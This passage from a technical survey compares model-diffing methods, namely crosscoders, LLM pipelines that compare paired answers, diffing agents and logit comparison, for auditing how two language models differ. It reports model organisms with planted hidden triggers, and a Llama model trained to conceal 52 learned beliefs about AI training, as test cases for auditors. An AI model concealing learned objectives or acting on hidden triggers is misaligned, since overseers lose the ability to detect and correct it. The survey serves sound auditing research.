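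The simplest informative test is to compare Qwen3-8B with its base version, which differs only in post-training. The two probably share most of their coordinates, so a researcher could add the feature's direction to the base model's activations. If the base model then writes in the government's voice, post-training didn't create the feature. If the direction is active on the same texts but adding it doesn't produce that voice, post-training probably connected an existing representation to new behavior. If the direction is not active on those texts and adding it doesn't produce the voice, post-training probably created the feature, although it may instead have rotated an existing feature's direction.

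Ruling out architecture requires the full design. A researcher could take Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid at the end of pretraining and train each further on one of two sets of answers about Chinese politics, one pro-government and one neutral, with two seeds for each combination. In each of the eight models, the researcher would look for a direction that separates pro-government from independent reporting, steer with it, and measure how far the answers move on a five-point scale. Suppose the results were:

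| | Pro-government answers | Neutral answers |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 3.0 and 2.6 | 0.4 and 0.2 |
| Olmo Hybrid | 2.7 and 2.9 | 0.3 and 0.1 |

The data effect would then be 2.55 and the architecture effect 0.05, while runs with different seeds differ by 0.2 to 0.4. That would be good evidence that the answers, rather than the architecture, produced the feature in these models. It wouldn't prove that Qwen acquired its feature the same way, because Qwen may have learned it during pretraining. To test that, the researcher would have to vary the pretraining text too, which is realistic only for much smaller models.

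## Checking the result against a comparison of outputs

All the methods so far need the models' activations, so outsiders can't use them on closed models such as Gemini. Anyone who can query two models can compare their outputs, whatever the models' widths, depths and tokenizers. The comparison also helps show what studying activations adds. If reading Qwen's answers next to Llama's would have revealed the same political censorship, the crosscoder's main contribution is a direction for steering that behavior.

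### Reading paired answers

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared two ways of turning answers into a list of differences. Both start with 1,000 prompts that real users sent to chatbots and one answer from each model. The first pipeline uses only language models:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each prompt with both answers and lists how the answers differ.
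2. The pipeline replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" count as the same kind of difference, and clusters the descriptions by meaning.
3. Gemini summarizes each cluster as one hypothesis, such as "Provides short and concise answers".
4. The pipeline assigns the hypothesis to the model behind most of the differences in the cluster. It discards the cluster if that model accounts for less than 65% of them.

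The second pipeline adapts a method from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which compared models from different companies, such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, reads every prompt and answer, and a public SAE on its layer 50 shows which features fire on the answer. The pipeline selects the features that differ most in how often they fire on the two models' answers, and Gemini turns them into 40 hypotheses.

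No features need to be aligned across models, because the same reader and dictionary process all the text. But the features come from the reader, so they describe the models' answers, not their internal representations. "Competitive" in the paper's title therefore refers to a comparison between two ways of reading outputs, and Kempf and colleagues didn't test either one against a crosscoder.

To score a hypothesis, they used 500 new prompts. A language model saw both answers in random order and chose the one that fit the hypothesis better, or neither, without knowing which model the hypothesis was about. If it chose the expected model $n_+$ times and the other model $n_-$ times out of $n$, then

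$$\text{frequency}=\frac{n_++n_-}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-}.$$

Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Three language models also rated how interesting and how abstract each hypothesis was, from 1 to 5. The last measure, the acceptance rate, is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the data they came from.

The researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Gemma-2-9B with a version trained to assume that the user is a woman, and two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. These are some of the hypotheses:

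| Pair | Pipeline | Hypothesis | Accuracy | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | language model | The fine-tune gives harmful or unethical advice | 100% | 3.4% |
| Qwen | language model | The fine-tune writes much shorter answers | 94.2% | 82.6% |
| Qwen | reader SAE | The fine-tune presents bad advice as a simple or certain solution | 96.5% | 17.2% |
| Gemma | language model | The fine-tune states false information with confidence | 72.0% | 26.5% |
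| Gemini | language model | The preview release organizes information in tables | 96.5% | 11.4% |
| Gemini | reader SAE | The preview release uses more pipe and hyphen characters for tables | 95.7% | 9.2% |

Overall, the two pipelines had similar accuracy, frequency and interest ratings, and the language-model pipeline usually had a higher acceptance rate. Accuracy averaged more than 87% on the two fine-tunes. On the Gemini releases it was only 63% for the language-model pipeline and 72% for the reader SAE, so many of those hypotheses were barely better than guesses. But some were clearly right. For example, a direct count showed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

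Only the language-model pipeline detected that the fine-tuned Qwen's answers averaged 68 tokens instead of 496. Length is a property of a whole answer, so a method that looks for features firing on individual tokens can easily miss it.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau et al., 2026) uses stricter statistics. A language model scores held-out answers one at a time without being told which model wrote them, and the pipeline keeps only hypotheses that pass a significance test, corrected to limit the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. To check the pipeline, the researchers compared two copies of a Gemini model, one of them instructed to adopt a persona. They tested 36 personas four times each, and the pipeline recovered the persona every time. Each run had up to 35 chances, because it used sets of prompts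 about the 35 other personas and needed only one match. On average, 65% of these sets produced a match, so the result isn't just luck.

### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts may never trigger a rare difference. In an informal research update on the Alignment Forum, Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed "diffing agents", which write their own prompts. Each agent is a language model instructed to assume the two models are identical until the evidence shows otherwise. It has ten turns and can request up to five answers at a time from each model. It looks for a pattern, tries to find prompts that break it, and then reports either one difference with evidence or no difference.

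The team ran the agent 50 times on each of three pairs of Gemini models, starting each run with a different seed prompt. The runs produced nearly 50 findings, and those that the team spot-checked held up. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro offered them only when the user mentioned self-harm. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always made the hero male and often named him Elias Thorne. Few users would ask the series of questions needed to notice either pattern.

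When both sides were the same model, the agents rarely reported a difference. The instructions set a 5% significance level, so two or three false findings would be expected in 50 runs even if each agent tested only one hypothesis. DeepMind expects that a separate agent validating each hypothesis would lower the rate of false findings.

The team also planted differences by giving one model a hidden instruction whenever a prompt met some condition. They used seven conditions and three behaviors. In one case, the model replied in French to prompts of under 30 words, and one agent worked out that it stopped doing so when prompts reached around 180 characters. In general, the agents identified the behavior better than the condition. When the condition was a spelling error, which none of the 50 seed prompts contained, one agent reported only an unrelated difference in how the models identified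 themselves.

A second experiment used subtler changes, such as answers about 10% longer or different indentation in Python code. Agents with access to both models almost always did better than agents with access to only the altered one, so the comparison itself helps.

### Differences that don't appear in the answers

Neither of Kempf and colleagues' pipelines found that the altered Gemma assumed a female user. The model does make this assumption when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to elicit it. Each model answered those 57 prompts 200 times. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed the user was a woman, and the two models didn't differ significantly. A repeat with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

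DeepMind's agents also missed it, although they could have asked the models about weddings. They reported that the altered model wrote shorter, plainer answers and no longer identified itself as an AI in safety-critical conversations. DeepMind attributes the miss to training having changed the altered model in more conspicuous ways than intended. That explanation is reasonable, but real training also has side effects, and an auditor worried about hidden assumptions would still have missed this one.

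Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but nobody seems to have tested this with a crosscoder. The main reason to examine the internals is that a feature can activate without affecting the answer. Even so, a DFC might not have put this difference in a reserved section, because both versions of Gemma surely represent gender and the fine-tune may only activate a shared feature more often.

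Other fine-tunes provide better evidence. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) subtracts a base model's activations from its fine-tune's on the first few tokens of random web text. In tests on 33 fine-tuned models, an agent given these differences was compared with agents that could only chat with the models. It was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training and over 30 times better at identifying details. But the method requires the two models to share coordinates, and the traces mostly disappeared when the training data also included ordinary text.

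Comparing outputs more closely can work even better. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, the method finds the 100 tokens whose scores rose most after fine-tuning, then counts how often each token appears among them. It identified more relevant tokens than the activation method at every mixture of training data tested, including one with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text.

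They also tried it on a Llama model that had learned 52 odd beliefs about AI training and then learned to hide them. The top tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched a belief that recipes with chocolate earn higher scores. But the researchers had the list of beliefs when they matched the tokens. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" or "math" would still have to work out what it meant.

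Logits therefore contain information that a few sampled answers don't. Using it requires a shared tokenizer but no dictionary. To remove the tokenizer requirement, Kocher and colleagues suggest pairing positions with the text-window algorithm described earlier and finding some way to match tokens across vocabularies. It is unclear whether this would help with unrelated models, because their logits differ for many uninteresting reasons. Kempf and colleagues looked for the positions where two Gemini releases disagreed most and found mainly differences in formatting.

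### Steering, abstraction and cost

A crosscoder feature comes with a direction for steering, even before anyone has a hypothesis about the models' outputs. A researcher who starts from a hypothesis has to compute a direction, which requires access to the weights. For example, after learning that a model avoids some topic, the researcher can take the difference in mean activation between answers with and without the avoidance.

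Hypotheses about outputs are easier to use when they describe a behavior rather than individual words. On the five-point abstraction scale, the language-model pipeline averaged between 3.8 and 4.3 for the three pairs, and the reader SAE averaged between 2.4 and 3.5. In the Gemini example, "uses tables" scored 3.0, and the hypothesis about pipe and hyphen characters scored 1.33. These scores don't transfer directly to DFC features, which range from leap years to alignment with a political party. Nobody seems to have rated these features on this scale.

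The difference in compute is large. Jiralerspong and Bricken needed about a day on three H100 GPUs to collect activations for each pair of models, plus the day on one H100 per crosscoder mentioned earlier. That is 96 GPU-hours for a single DFC and 144 for three with different seeds. If the 500,000 labeling queries per experiment covered the whole dictionary evenly, labeling only the two reserved sections would take about 50,000 queries.

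By comparison, Kempf and colleagues' language-model pipeline needs no training, and testing 40 hypotheses with it takes roughly 10,000 queries: 3,000 to generate answers, 1,000 to list differences and 6,000 to judge the hypotheses in batches of ten. Fifty runs of a diffing agent take at most 500 turns, plus the answers it requests. The reader SAE also takes little compute to use once somebody has trained it, although the researcher needs enough hardware to run a 70-billion-parameter model.

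### Testing both approaches on one pair

No published study seems to have run output-based and feature-level diffing on the same two models with different architectures. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B would be a good choice because DFC results for them already exist. One team could train three DFCs while another ran the language-model pipeline and 50 diffing agents, with neither team seeing the other's results. Each team would submit its 50 best hypotheses about behavior, and Pope and colleagues' blinded test would check them all on new prompts.

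This would show which approach finds more real differences, but not how many both miss. To measure that, the researchers need to plant differences. *Delta-Crosscoder* did this for feature-level methods on 10 fine-tuned models. Its own design found a relevant feature in all 10, and a crosscoder with designated shared features found one in 6. All of these comparisons were between a model and its fine-tune.

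For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could fine-tune Qwen to have 20 new behaviors. Five would appear in most answers, five only on a common topic, five only on a rare topic, and five only after an exact phrase. They would also train both models to have five other behaviors. Reporting any of these shared behaviors as exclusive to Qwen would be a false positive.

The fine-tuning should include plenty of ordinary text, since narrow fine-tuning leaves unusually obvious traces. It should also use several training methods, because *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the way researchers plant a behavior strongly affects how well interpretability methods work on it. A copy of Qwen fine-tuned on ordinary text alone would reveal side effects such as shorter answers. The rare topics and exact phrases should be no more common in the DFC's training text than in practice, or the test would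 favor the DFC.

The output-based methods would probably find most of the first ten behaviors with much less effort. The DFC has its best chance on the rare topics, which might appear hundreds of times in 100 million tokens but never in 1,000 prompts. Neither approach is likely to find the exact phrases.

### Which method to use

Until someone runs this test, it makes sense to compare outputs first, because that takes fewer resources, and to train a crosscoder if the answers leave a specific worry unresolved.

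| Purpose | Method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check a new release of a closed model | Language model that compares paired answers | Finds only what the prompts elicit |
| Find changes in wording or formatting | SAE in a third model that reads the answers | Misses properties of whole answers |
| Look for behavior under unusual conditions | Diffing agents, with separate validation | May report only the most obvious differences |
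| Find out what a fine-tune learned | Comparison of logits | Needs a shared tokenizer |
| Look for unknown differences inside two open models | DFCs trained from several seeds | Expensive, with many false positives |
| Test whether a direction controls a known behavior | Steering with a crosscoder feature or a difference in means | Needs open weights |
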